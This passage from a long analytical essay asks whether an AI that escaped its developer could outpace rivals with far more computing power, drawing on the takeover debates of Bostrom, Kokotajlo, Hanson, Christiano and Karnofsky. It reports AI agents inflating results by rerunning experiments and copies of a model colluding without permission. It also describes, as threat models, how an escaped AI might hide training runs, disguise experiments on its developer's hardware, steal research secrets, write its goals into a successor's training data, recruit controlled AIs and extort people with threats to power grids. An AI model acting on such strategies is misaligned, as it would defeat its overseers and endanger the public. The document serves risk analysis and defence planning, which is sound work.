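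The rival also has human researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research as a set of interdependent tasks, some of which only humans can do. The share of human-only tasks shrinks as AI improves, but an escaped AI would have to hire or deceive people to do any that remain. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks in AI research, including maintaining large clusters and recovering training runs that go wrong.

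OpenAI reports that its agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35% in launching them and 25% in writing code for the systems that run finished models. An escaped AI would need that last skill as soon as it moved to unfamiliar hardware. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) identifies data as another possible bottleneck, and an escaped AI would lose access to the data its developer was still collecting.

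### A two-sided example

Suppose an escaped AI is six months ahead of its best rival, meaning that the rival would need six months at its usual pace to reach the same level. The escaped AI has 1% of the rival's computing power, about what 10,000 chips would be against a developer with a million. Suppose also that the speed of progress rises with computing power to the power 0.4. All these numbers are illustrative. The escaped AI's speed relative to its rival is then

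0.01^0.4 ≈ 0.16

Each month, the rival gains one month of progress and the escaped AI gains 0.16, so the gap closes by 0.84. The rival catches up after 6 / 0.84, or about seven months.

The escaped AI stays ahead only if its greater ability makes up for the missing chips. If *m* is how many times as productive its research is with the same hardware, *c* is its share of the rival's computing power and β is the exponent, then

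months until the rival catches up = 6 / (1 − *m* × *c*^β)

If *m* exceeds 1/*c*^β (about 6.3 in this example), the rival never catches up. The table gives the number of months when *m* is 1 and, in brackets, the productivity needed to stay ahead.

| Share of rival's computing power | Exponent 0.2 | Exponent 0.4 | Exponent 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8.0 months (4.0×) | 6.4 months (16×) | 6.1 months (63×) |
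| 1% | 10.0 months (2.5×) | 7.1 months (6.3×) | 6.4 months (16×) |
| 10% | 16.3 months (1.6×) | 10.0 months (2.5×) | 8.0 months (4.0×) |

In the table, the time rivals take to catch up varies much less than the productivity the escaped AI would need to stay ahead for good. With 0.1% or 1% of the hardware, the escaped AI stays ahead for little more than the six months it started with, unless extra computing power does very little for research. With 10% of the hardware and an exponent of 0.2, it would need to be only 1.6 times as productive to stay ahead for good. Keeping an escaped AI from reaching a tenth of a leading developer's hardware therefore matters a great deal.

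METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives a rare direct measurement of how much more productive a lead of a few months makes a model. METR randomly assigned people to work with either Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, released about four months apart, and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. That is far below 6.3. If the escaped AI's research were 1.8 times as productive, its rival would catch up after 8.4 months instead of 7.1. The study was a pilot with a single task, and people did part of the work, so the figure could be quite different for an AI working alone.

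Faster researchers also don't speed up a whole research programme by the same factor. In a July note, a METR researcher guessed that Anthropic's overall research would go twice as fast once its researchers were about 3.5 times as productive, since research depends on computing power as well as labour. That implies that research speed rises with labour productivity to the power of about 0.55. By the same rule, an escaped AI would need to be about 28 times as productive as a researcher to progress 6.3 times as fast.

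The example keeps *m* constant, but in reality it would change with the gap. As the rival caught up, the escaped AI's advantage in skill would shrink, so the rival would close the remaining gap sooner than in the example. If the escaped AI started above the threshold, its lead would grow and so would its advantage in skill. A small difference at the start could therefore decide whether the escaped AI's lead grew or disappeared, most plausibly if it were the first model that could do research without human help.

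### How much AI speeds up research so far

The strongest evidence that AI is speeding up its own development comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 people and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that they were confident the cause was not faster growth in training compute, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

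Benchmark scores also suggest that AI models are improving faster than before, but how much faster is uncertain. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, its models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4 (Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had said of Mythos 5 a few months earlier (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR treated such answers as very weak evidence.

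Google DeepMind reported in October that it had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress. Its report drew on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists, according to iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a person's edits. The company's internal index of Gemini's ability had grown by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before that, but the difference was not statistically significant. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more investment and computing power.

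DeepMind's growth was 1.3 times its earlier rate, the low end of METR's range for Anthropic, so the two companies' results are closer than the headlines suggest. OpenAI's survey of its researchers also fits a modest effect. To keep the best coding agents for three months, they would give up a median of 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. With exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for computing power, either loss would slow research by a factor of 1.2 to 1.3. However, *Google AI models are improving themselves* (Mint, 2026) reports that by the end of November DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was crediting the company's faster progress to AI's help in building new models.

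People still direct most of this research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which models worked without human direction. Each model had to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper it had never seen. In the paper's method, an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's technique failed to improve performance. A generous reading would give Sol 35%, but its method made training much slower and seems to have been copied from earlier work. Newer models that probably knew the paper still couldn't match its results, so the models had trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

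Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and wrote in their reasoning that this would inflate the result. A researcher at a company can catch this, but an escaped AI that did the same might use scarce chips on methods that don't work, then build its next version on them. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* likewise found in two case studies that agents make progress where success is easy to check, but not yet on open-ended research.

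The measured speed-ups therefore apply mainly to AI still under control, because they come from people and AI working together in companies with enormous computing power. An escaped AI takes only the model with it. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) argues that the best developers gain by using their unreleased models to build the next ones, and that how well an organisation uses a model can matter as much as the model itself. If the rival in the example doubled its pace after the escape but the escaped AI did not, the rival would catch up in 3.3 months instead of 7.1.

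This could change quickly. METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role, and no clear bottleneck in the next 12 months, although it was not confident about that. Mowshowitz says a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. If AI could do every research task, an escaped AI would no longer be held back by its lack of human staff, but its rival would still have 100 times the chips.

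### Hiding from people while training a successor

A forum post, *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI*, argues that an escaped AI has to hide, gather resources and improve itself, and that these tasks interfere with one another. Large training runs are easy to notice, and earning money or seizing computers takes time away from research. The AI could alternate between the tasks, but it would lose ground to every AI project that can train openly. The post compares an escaped AI to a start-up that also has to hide its owner and its purpose.

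A commenter replied that keeping training runs secret isn't difficult, since outsiders know nothing about those of several small AI companies. The post's author answered that the companies providing the data centres presumably know who their customers are. The author's point is stronger for large runs. A start-up can keep what it trains private, but its landlord, bank and cloud provider still know the company exists. For a run on 10,000 H100s, which draw 13 megawatts, an escaped AI would have to convince them for months that a false customer was real. The commenter's point holds better for further training on a few dozen chips, which looks like any small company's work.

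An AI whose main goal was to become more capable might do better to stay on its developer's hardware, where it could try to disguise its own experiments as ordinary work. Clymer and colleagues recommend that companies be able to detect unauthorised training runs and large amounts of unexplained computing by their own agents.

Training a successor also carries a risk for the escaped AI. Developers can't yet reliably give a model the aims they want, and an escaped AI would face the same difficulty with fewer chips for testing. A more capable successor with different aims could report the original AI to the authorities or take over its hardware. An AI that cared about its own aims might therefore improve only its tools, or train its weights very lightly, giving up the largest gains.

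This would restrain only some AIs. One that wanted to finish a task, as the agents of 2026 apparently did, might not care what its successor valued. Others might find a way to pass on their goals. Clymer and colleagues warn that AI agents inside a company could hide goals in the training data they write for new models. An escaped AI could openly write its goals into its successor's training data, and it might be better than people at judging whether the successor had adopted them. Companies face a similar problem, since one that can't tell whether its new model is safe should hesitate to use it against an escaped AI.

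### Stolen secrets, cheap gains and pauses

An escaped AI might take its developer's research secrets as well as its own weights. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that publishing the details risked "handing out a roadmap for others" (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). An AI that worked in the company's research systems could copy those details and the training code. Clymer and colleagues point out that thieves with such software could build stronger systems without first assembling a team of researchers.

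Stolen secrets give the escaped AI a head start, but they don't make it improve much faster unless they help it do research better. If unused ideas in the stolen files were worth another three months of progress, and the AI had enough chips to apply them, its lead in the example would grow from six months to nine, and the rival would catch up after 10.7 months. But many of the best ideas might need more hardware than the AI had.

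Some gains need very little hardware. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent whose algorithmic changes cut the training time of language models by 1%. A long series of such discoveries might let an escaped AI do much more with the same chips. In the case most favourable to the AI, research labour substitutes well for computing power, and better algorithms let it run more AI researchers, who then improve the algorithms further at an accelerating pace.

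Even then, the rival runs the same loop on 100 times as many chips. Suppose φ is 1 and λ is 0.4, which is enough for an explosion. Once AI does nearly all the research, each side's growth rate depends on the quality of its algorithms multiplied by its computing power. With 1% of the rival's chips, the escaped AI grows faster only if its algorithms are more than 100 times as good. For a six-month lead to make them that much better, algorithms would have to improve 10,000-fold a year. A single discovery that rivals missed could give the escaped AI part of that advantage, but the discovery would have to stay secret.

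A pause by the defenders would help the escaped AI more reliably. In the example, the rival catches up about 1.2 months later for each month it stops improving, because the escaped AI keeps improving. OpenAI's 11-day pause in September would have delayed that catch-up by about 13 days. A three-month pause would move it from 7.1 months after the escape to 10.7, and a six-month pause would move it to 14.3.

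A slowdown can do more harm than a short pause. A rival working at half speed would take 17.6 months to catch up, and one working below 16% of its normal speed would fall further behind. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to slow down together so that safety work could catch up, but an escaped AI would not be a party to any such agreement. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported his proposal, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it.

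Pausing might still be right if the defenders' own next model could be dangerous, or if they needed the training chips to search for the escaped copies. A pause would set the defenders back least if only the developer whose model had escaped stopped training. Another developer at the same level could continue training at full speed, and the seven months in the example would not change.

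## Whether a lead or the larger share of resources would decide the outcome

In the two-sided example, an escaped AI with a six-month lead had about seven months before a rival with 100 times its computing power caught up. Long before any AI broke out of a test environment, theorists were arguing about whether such a lead could decide the outcome.

### When a lead of months is enough

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced the main terms. A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead in technology and other areas large enough for one party to take over the world if it tried. Bostrom asked whether the first project to build a machine far more intelligent than people would gain one. He compared the project's lead with the length of the *take-off*, the time an AI needs to get from human level to far above it.

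To judge how long leads usually last, Bostrom looked at six technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union competed. The slower country trailed by about 49 months with the atomic bomb, 36 with the hydrogen bomb and 60 with missiles carrying several separately aimed warheads. The gap was only four months each for satellites and intercontinental missiles, and one month for human spaceflight. The leader would usually finish a take-off of days or weeks before anyone else had started, but if take-off lasted decades, several projects would go through it at once and none would be far enough ahead to decide the outcome.

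A take-off of about a year could go either way. In Bostrom's example, a project needs nine months to get from human level to the *crossover*, the point after which the AI's own work contributes more to its improvement than everyone else's work does. It then needs only three more months to reach superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead finishes before its rival even reaches the crossover:

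margin = lead − time from crossover to superintelligence = 6 − 3 = 3 months

So the lead only has to be longer than the final, fast stretch. Bostrom expects that stretch to be fast because a better AI is also a better AI researcher. In one of his models, capability doubles every 18 months before the crossover. The first doubling after the crossover takes 7.5 months, and within 17.9 months of the crossover the system is a thousand times as capable. The model assumes that improvement gets easier in proportion to the system's capability, which nobody has established.

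Bostrom had in mind a project that keeps its hardware and staff, but an AI that escapes with its weights loses both. In the two-sided example, it progresses at 0.16 times its rival's pace, so it needs 6.3 months to make the progress its rival makes in one. With a six-month lead, it reaches superintelligence first only if it escapes with less than about five weeks of ordinary progress left to make. To finish before the rival reaches the crossover, it has to escape with less than about 17 days of ordinary progress left. These limits assume the escaped AI has a hundredth of the rival's computing power. With a tenth, they become four months and two months. An AI that stayed unnoticed on its developer's machines would lose much less speed, and Bostrom's condition would apply almost unchanged.

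Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes a similar case about countries. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his view that a lead of "mere months could be decisive" if AI improves explosively, because months could separate human-level systems from greatly superhuman ones. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, he points to the Gulf War, in which forces with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years defeated an army of equal or larger size. But the winning coalition was also much richer and had air bases, supply ships and months to prepare. An escaped AI would have better technology but none of these other advantages.

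### Leads in ideas and leads in time

Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that even a gradual take-off could give one project a decisive advantage. He thought that a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else during the industrial era could have conquered the world, since technology changed so quickly that the best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. If AI brings similar change 10 to 100 times as fast, the equivalent lead would be four months to three years, and technology companies often have leads that long. He put the chance of one AI or AI project gaining such an advantage at 30% or more.

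Kokotajlo later withdrew the argument, explaining in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose a project has 120 ideas that its rivals lack. If the rivals discover ten ideas a month, the project is a year ahead. If AI lets them discover 100 a month, it is only about five weeks ahead.

A project can keep its lead in time by speeding up as much as its rivals. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If most new ideas come from public research, though, both projects speed up mainly because of the same research, and the lead in time shrinks. He still thought that a company doing about 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a take-off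 lasting several years would probably have enough. An escaped AI with 1% of a single rival's chips would be far below that share.

One reader asked whether the power to win might depend on the lead in ideas after all, and Kokotajlo answered that it might. If so, faster progress would help whoever is ahead, because a lead of the same few months would mean a larger difference in ability. If an AI escaped during a period of rapid progress, its lead would run out sooner, but until then it might be able to do things that no defender understood.

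### Hanson's case that progress is too widely shared

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that any small project could get far ahead of everyone else. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes a passage describing the scenario he rejects, in which a small team with tiny resources by global standards finds one big innovation in AI design and rapidly outgrows the rest of the world.

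In a review of Bostrom's book, Hanson objects that intelligence consists of a great many separate skills. No single improvement would raise them all, so a project would have to make thousands of advances while the rest of the world was also trying to make them. Better software helps people write still better software, but it helps people everywhere, so no one project gains much advantage. A project that hides its discoveries stops others from using them, but it also gives up the income from selling them.

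In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson adds that three things are each rare: sudden large advances, techniques that improve many abilities at once, and powerful techniques that stay secret within one project. If, for illustration, each had a one-in-ten chance and they were independent, all three would occur together one time in a thousand. One reader replied that the first two tend to come together, because a method of self-improvement would cause both. If they always did, the chance would be one in a hundred. The strength of Hanson's argument therefore depends on how independent the three are.

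*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects to Hanson's use of long-run growth trends. To predict what a 100-megaton bomb would do to New York, someone would start from the energy it releases. The history of economic growth would be little help, and it may be no more useful for predicting the effects of a new kind of cause, such as self-improving AI.

Hanson's argument is about how a small project could get ahead. An escaped AI could skip that step by taking its developer's finished model, but the argument does give reason to doubt that it could then get further ahead with a few thousand chips.

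Kokotajlo answered that a secretive project doesn't need to discover more than the rest of the world combined, because it can use everything the world publishes as well as its own ideas. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that companies also get access to each other's private advances by trading, and that a project which refused to trade would fall behind. An escaped AI could read the published research, but it could hardly license companies' private advances, so it would have to steal them.

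Recent evidence suggests that leads are hard to keep. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the ease of catching up makes a decisive advantage less likely, but says this could change if each AI system found better algorithms for the next one and the gains didn't diminish. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China without gaining a lasting lead in capability. This also weakens the case for relying on greater resources, because if ten times the hardware doesn't reliably produce a better model, defenders can't assume that 82 times will.

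### The strategy-stealing assumption

In 2019 Christiano described a reason to expect the larger side to keep what it has. Suppose that unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. The argument, which builds on earlier work by Jessica Taylor, has three steps:

1. People could divide their share into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI.
2. For any strategy the AI could use to gain influence over the future, a group of the same size could use a similar strategy and gain about as much.
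3. Each group should therefore end up with about as much influence as the AI, which leaves people with 99% of it.

The second step is the *strategy-stealing assumption*. Its name comes from proofs about games such as Hex, where the first player could use any winning strategy the second player had. The influence it concerns must be flexible, meaning things like money, hardware and security that people can later use however they choose.

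Christiano wrote about the assumption largely to find out where it fails. He worries most that it might fail because people can't align AI. "Build a very capable AI and let it act" is a good strategy for the AI, but people can copy it only if the AI they build does what they want. After an escape, the only part of the defenders' 99% that counts is therefore the hardware that can run a rival AI under their control.

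The second step also holds only if both sides have similar technology. If the escaped AI is stronger, 99 groups of the same size can't all do what it does, at least until their models catch up. The majority can make up for this with numbers only if *r*, the number of weaker copies needed to match a stronger one, is small enough.

People also want things other than influence. An AI might put everything it has into the contest, while hospitals, shops and advertisers go on using most of the world's chips for their own work. If people committed only a tenth of their 99%, the AI would have

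1 / (1 + 9.9) ≈ 9%

of the resources in play instead of 1%. Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage that leaves the rest of the argument intact. After an escape, though, the one time might be the week that mattered. In the middle case for usable hardware, the defenders committed only about 2% of the world's chips.

Slow delegation works the same way, as when a hunter AI has to wait for permission at every step. One critic of the assumption saw a deeper conflict, because an AI that respects its users' wishes will also respect their mistakes, while its opponent exploits those mistakes. Christiano answered that a good assistant would follow broader wishes, such as gaining resources while keeping its user in control. His answer depends on people trusting an AI with broad instructions in an emergency, and they might trust it less after an escape.

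An AI with one simple aim may also act as a unit more easily than a majority that disagrees about what it wants. The agents of July 2026 did not act together well, since some blocked each other's work and others refused to take part. Other failures on Christiano's list, such as the gradual drift of human values, take generations and so matter little in a contest that lasts months.

Human fragility may matter most. People need food, hospitals and a habitable climate, and an AI that needs none of these could gain by threatening them. The defenders can't use the same strategy, because the damage would only add to their own losses. The law also limits the defenders, since a company needs the owner's permission to use a computer that an escaped AI can take over without it.

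### What the conquest of Mexico shows

Small forces have sometimes beaten much larger ones. In the discussion under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post on Bostrom's chapter, one participant said that Cortés and Pizarro each conquered an empire of millions with a few hundred men. Others objected that European diseases had killed much of the population and that local rebels had made the Spanish side far larger than a few hundred. Kokotajlo replied years later that an AI could find allies too, and that it might advise one side in a human war and be in charge when the war ended.

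The Spanish won by gaining the use of other people's resources, so their victory doesn't show that skill alone can beat a much larger side that stays united. The participants also disagreed about America's nuclear monopoly after 1945, which Bostrom discusses as a possible decisive advantage that the United States didn't use. One participant doubted that a few bombs would have beaten the Soviet Union, which had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942.

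Christiano, who also took part, thought a productive AI project was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to steal the world's resources. He agreed that very fast changes could give a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised everyone. For example, he said a sudden change in what is valuable might take a company from 0.01% of the world's resources to 90%. AI chips have already risen in value somewhat like this, but the companies and governments that hold most of them would be an escaped AI's opponents.

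### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky makes a case for AI winning that doesn't need superintelligence. In Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), the AIs are only about as capable as skilled people, but there are a great many of them. Training a model takes far more computing than running it, so whoever trains the first human-level AI can then use the same hardware to run an enormous number of copies. Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10^30 operations and that one copy needs 10^14 operations a second:

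10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds ≈ 300 million years

That is enough to run about 300 million copies for a year each, a number equal to roughly 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on the hardware they already had.

The copies in this calculation run on the developer's hardware. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, so in theory it could run ten of Karnofsky's copies. An escaped AI would need about 32 million H100s to run all 300 million copies, which is more than four-fifths of the estimated world total. With 10,000 H100s, it could run 100,000 copies, while the defenders in the middle case could run 8.2 million copies that each need the same computing power. If the two sides' models are about equally capable, the side with more hardware has the advantage in numbers, and after an escape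 that would normally be people.

Karnofsky's main scenario is one in which AIs throughout the economy want to overthrow people and coordinate to do it, rather than a single escape. They behave well while companies put them to work, then act together once they have a "headquarters", a place where people can't shut them down. It could be property rented through human allies, or a company's own servers with faked records of what they are doing. Karnofsky argues that what counts is the total resources of AIs against those of people. Some people object that many companies and governments would have AI and would keep each other in check, but he replies that this doesn't help if the AIs side with one another.

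Karnofsky and Christiano both expect the side with most of the resources to do well. Their conclusions differ because they disagree about which side the AIs running on those resources would take.

Karnofsky also considers a world that deliberately runs few AIs. A single escaped AI could then expand into all the idle hardware, a situation he describes with Carl Shulman's phrase "dry tinder everywhere". Little hardware is idle in late 2026, but a long pause in AI use that left data centres idle could bring that danger back.

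### If controlled systems changed sides

Defectors count twice, because they leave one side and join the other. If *D* is the number of defending chips, *E* the number of escaped ones and *f* the share of defending chips whose AI secretly works for the escaped AI, the ratio becomes

(1 − *f*) × *D* / (*E* + *f* × *D*)

The table starts from the middle case of 820,000 defending chips against 10,000. The last column shows what happens if the same share of the defenders' AI merely fails to do its job, for instance because it has the same fault as the escaped model.

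| Share affected | AI changes sides | AI is only useless |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82 to 1 | 82 to 1 |
| 1% | 45 to 1 | 81 to 1 |
| 10% | 8 to 1 | 74 to 1 |
| 49% | about 1 to 1 | 42 to 1 |

At every level, collusion is much worse than a shared fault. The table understates the harm from both, because one corrupted monitor in the right place could hide an intruder from all the others.

Whether AIs would collude is a separate matter. Kokotajlo, in a comment under his review, imagines powerful AIs deciding that the time has come to defect together, as members of a coup do. Karnofsky thinks they would have many ways to contact each other, including ordinary email. In the July break-in, copies of one model found each other and worked together without permission, although they already shared a task. Nobody has publicly documented AIs from competing developers working together to help one of them stay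 free.

Bostrom gives a reason why AIs might not join forces to seize power. If 60 people out of 100 can seize power, then 35 of those 60 can push out the other 25, and so on, so each conspirator has reason to fear being pushed out after they succeed. He thought a single unified AI would avoid this problem. A coalition of AIs with different aims would still face it, and a controlled AI with little to gain from an escaped AI's victory might do better by reporting the attempt to recruit it. Copies of the escaped model are the most likely recruits, which is another reason for defenders to rely on models from several developers.

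### Threats and bargains

An escaped AI could also get what it wanted without winning. In bargaining theory, a side's *disagreement point* is what it gets if there is no deal. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) applies this idea to people and AI, and notes that disagreement needn't mean war. A weak party can gain a lot by making the other side worse off if they fail to reach a deal.

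Suppose an escaped AI threatens $100 billion of damage to power grids. The defenders could hunt it down for $1 billion and have a 90% chance of removing it before it acts. Going by expected cost alone, they would pay up to

1 + 0.1 × 100 = $11 billion

to avoid the fight. If better preparation raised their chance of success to 99%, the figure would fall to $2 billion. The AI's share of the world's chips doesn't appear in the sum. The larger side's resources help only if they reduce the damage or the chance that it happens, so backup power and early detection weaken a threat more than extra chips that nobody has put to use.

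The defenders would also have to believe that meeting the AI's demands would end the threat. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives the example of ransomware, which works better when the hacker can credibly promise to restore the data. The ability to make binding commitments, which helps AIs cooperate, would also make their threats more convincing. An AI that people know to be deceptive would struggle to convince them that it would keep a promise, and one with many independent copies might not be able to keep it. Giving in would also show other AIs that threats work.

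*Human-AI Mutualism* takes another problem from the theory of war. A party that is getting stronger can't credibly promise to keep today's terms, so the declining party may prefer to fight early. If the escaped AI is improving faster than its rivals, people have a reason to act at once, whatever it offers. In the two-sided example, however, the AI is in relative decline. The defenders can then be somewhat patient, and the AI has most reason to strike or make demands in the first weeks, when its lead is longest and people know least.

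*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) treats the same choice as a game in which people either trust the AI or try to shut it down, and the AI either cooperates or fights. If the AI would gain from fighting, or do just as well either way, conflict is the only stable outcome. If it would lose by fighting, peace is possible, but each side may still attack because it expects the other to. Once an AI has escaped, people have usually begun trying to shut it down, so peace would require an explicit offer that the AI preferred to fighting.

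It might be hard to find such an offer. Generous and colleagues warn that a rogue AI might be impossible to deter or threaten, because its motives could be unlike those of any state or terrorist group. It has no cities to protect, and losing one copy may not matter to it. An AI that wanted to survive or keep its hardware would at least have something to lose, and one that only wanted to finish a task might accept help with it, which could be easy to provide. Neither kind is certain to reach a deal, however intelligent it is. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argues that bargaining is a distinct skill, and that capable parties can still end up in a destructive conflict because they hold false beliefs about each other, disagree about what is fair or have committed themselves to incompatible demands.

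A long stand-off is also possible, and it would favour whichever side was improving faster. Karnofsky suggests that an AI headquarters might become dangerous enough that people hesitate to attack it, as they do with many small countries, while the full extent of the threat stays unclear.

### What each position needs to be true

| Position | Facts it needs |
|---|---|
| A lead of months is decisive (Bostrom) | The AI escapes just before a sharp acceleration, or keeps enough hardware to go through it first, and can turn its ability into control before rivals follow |
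| A gradual take-off can also give a decisive advantage (Kokotajlo, 2019) | The AI does a large share of all important research and keeps it secret, or winning depends on the lead in ideas and not in time |
| Progress is too widely shared for that (Hanson) | Improvement comes from many separate advances, and rivals can make or obtain most of them |
| The majority keeps its share (Christiano) | Controlled rivals are nearly as capable and do what people want, their owners commit enough hardware in time, and people can withstand threats |
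| AI wins by numbers (Karnofsky) | AIs on legitimately owned hardware act together against people, or the escaped AI gains a comparable amount of hardware |
| A weaker AI can force concessions | It can do serious harm before anyone stops it, and people believe both its threat and its promise |
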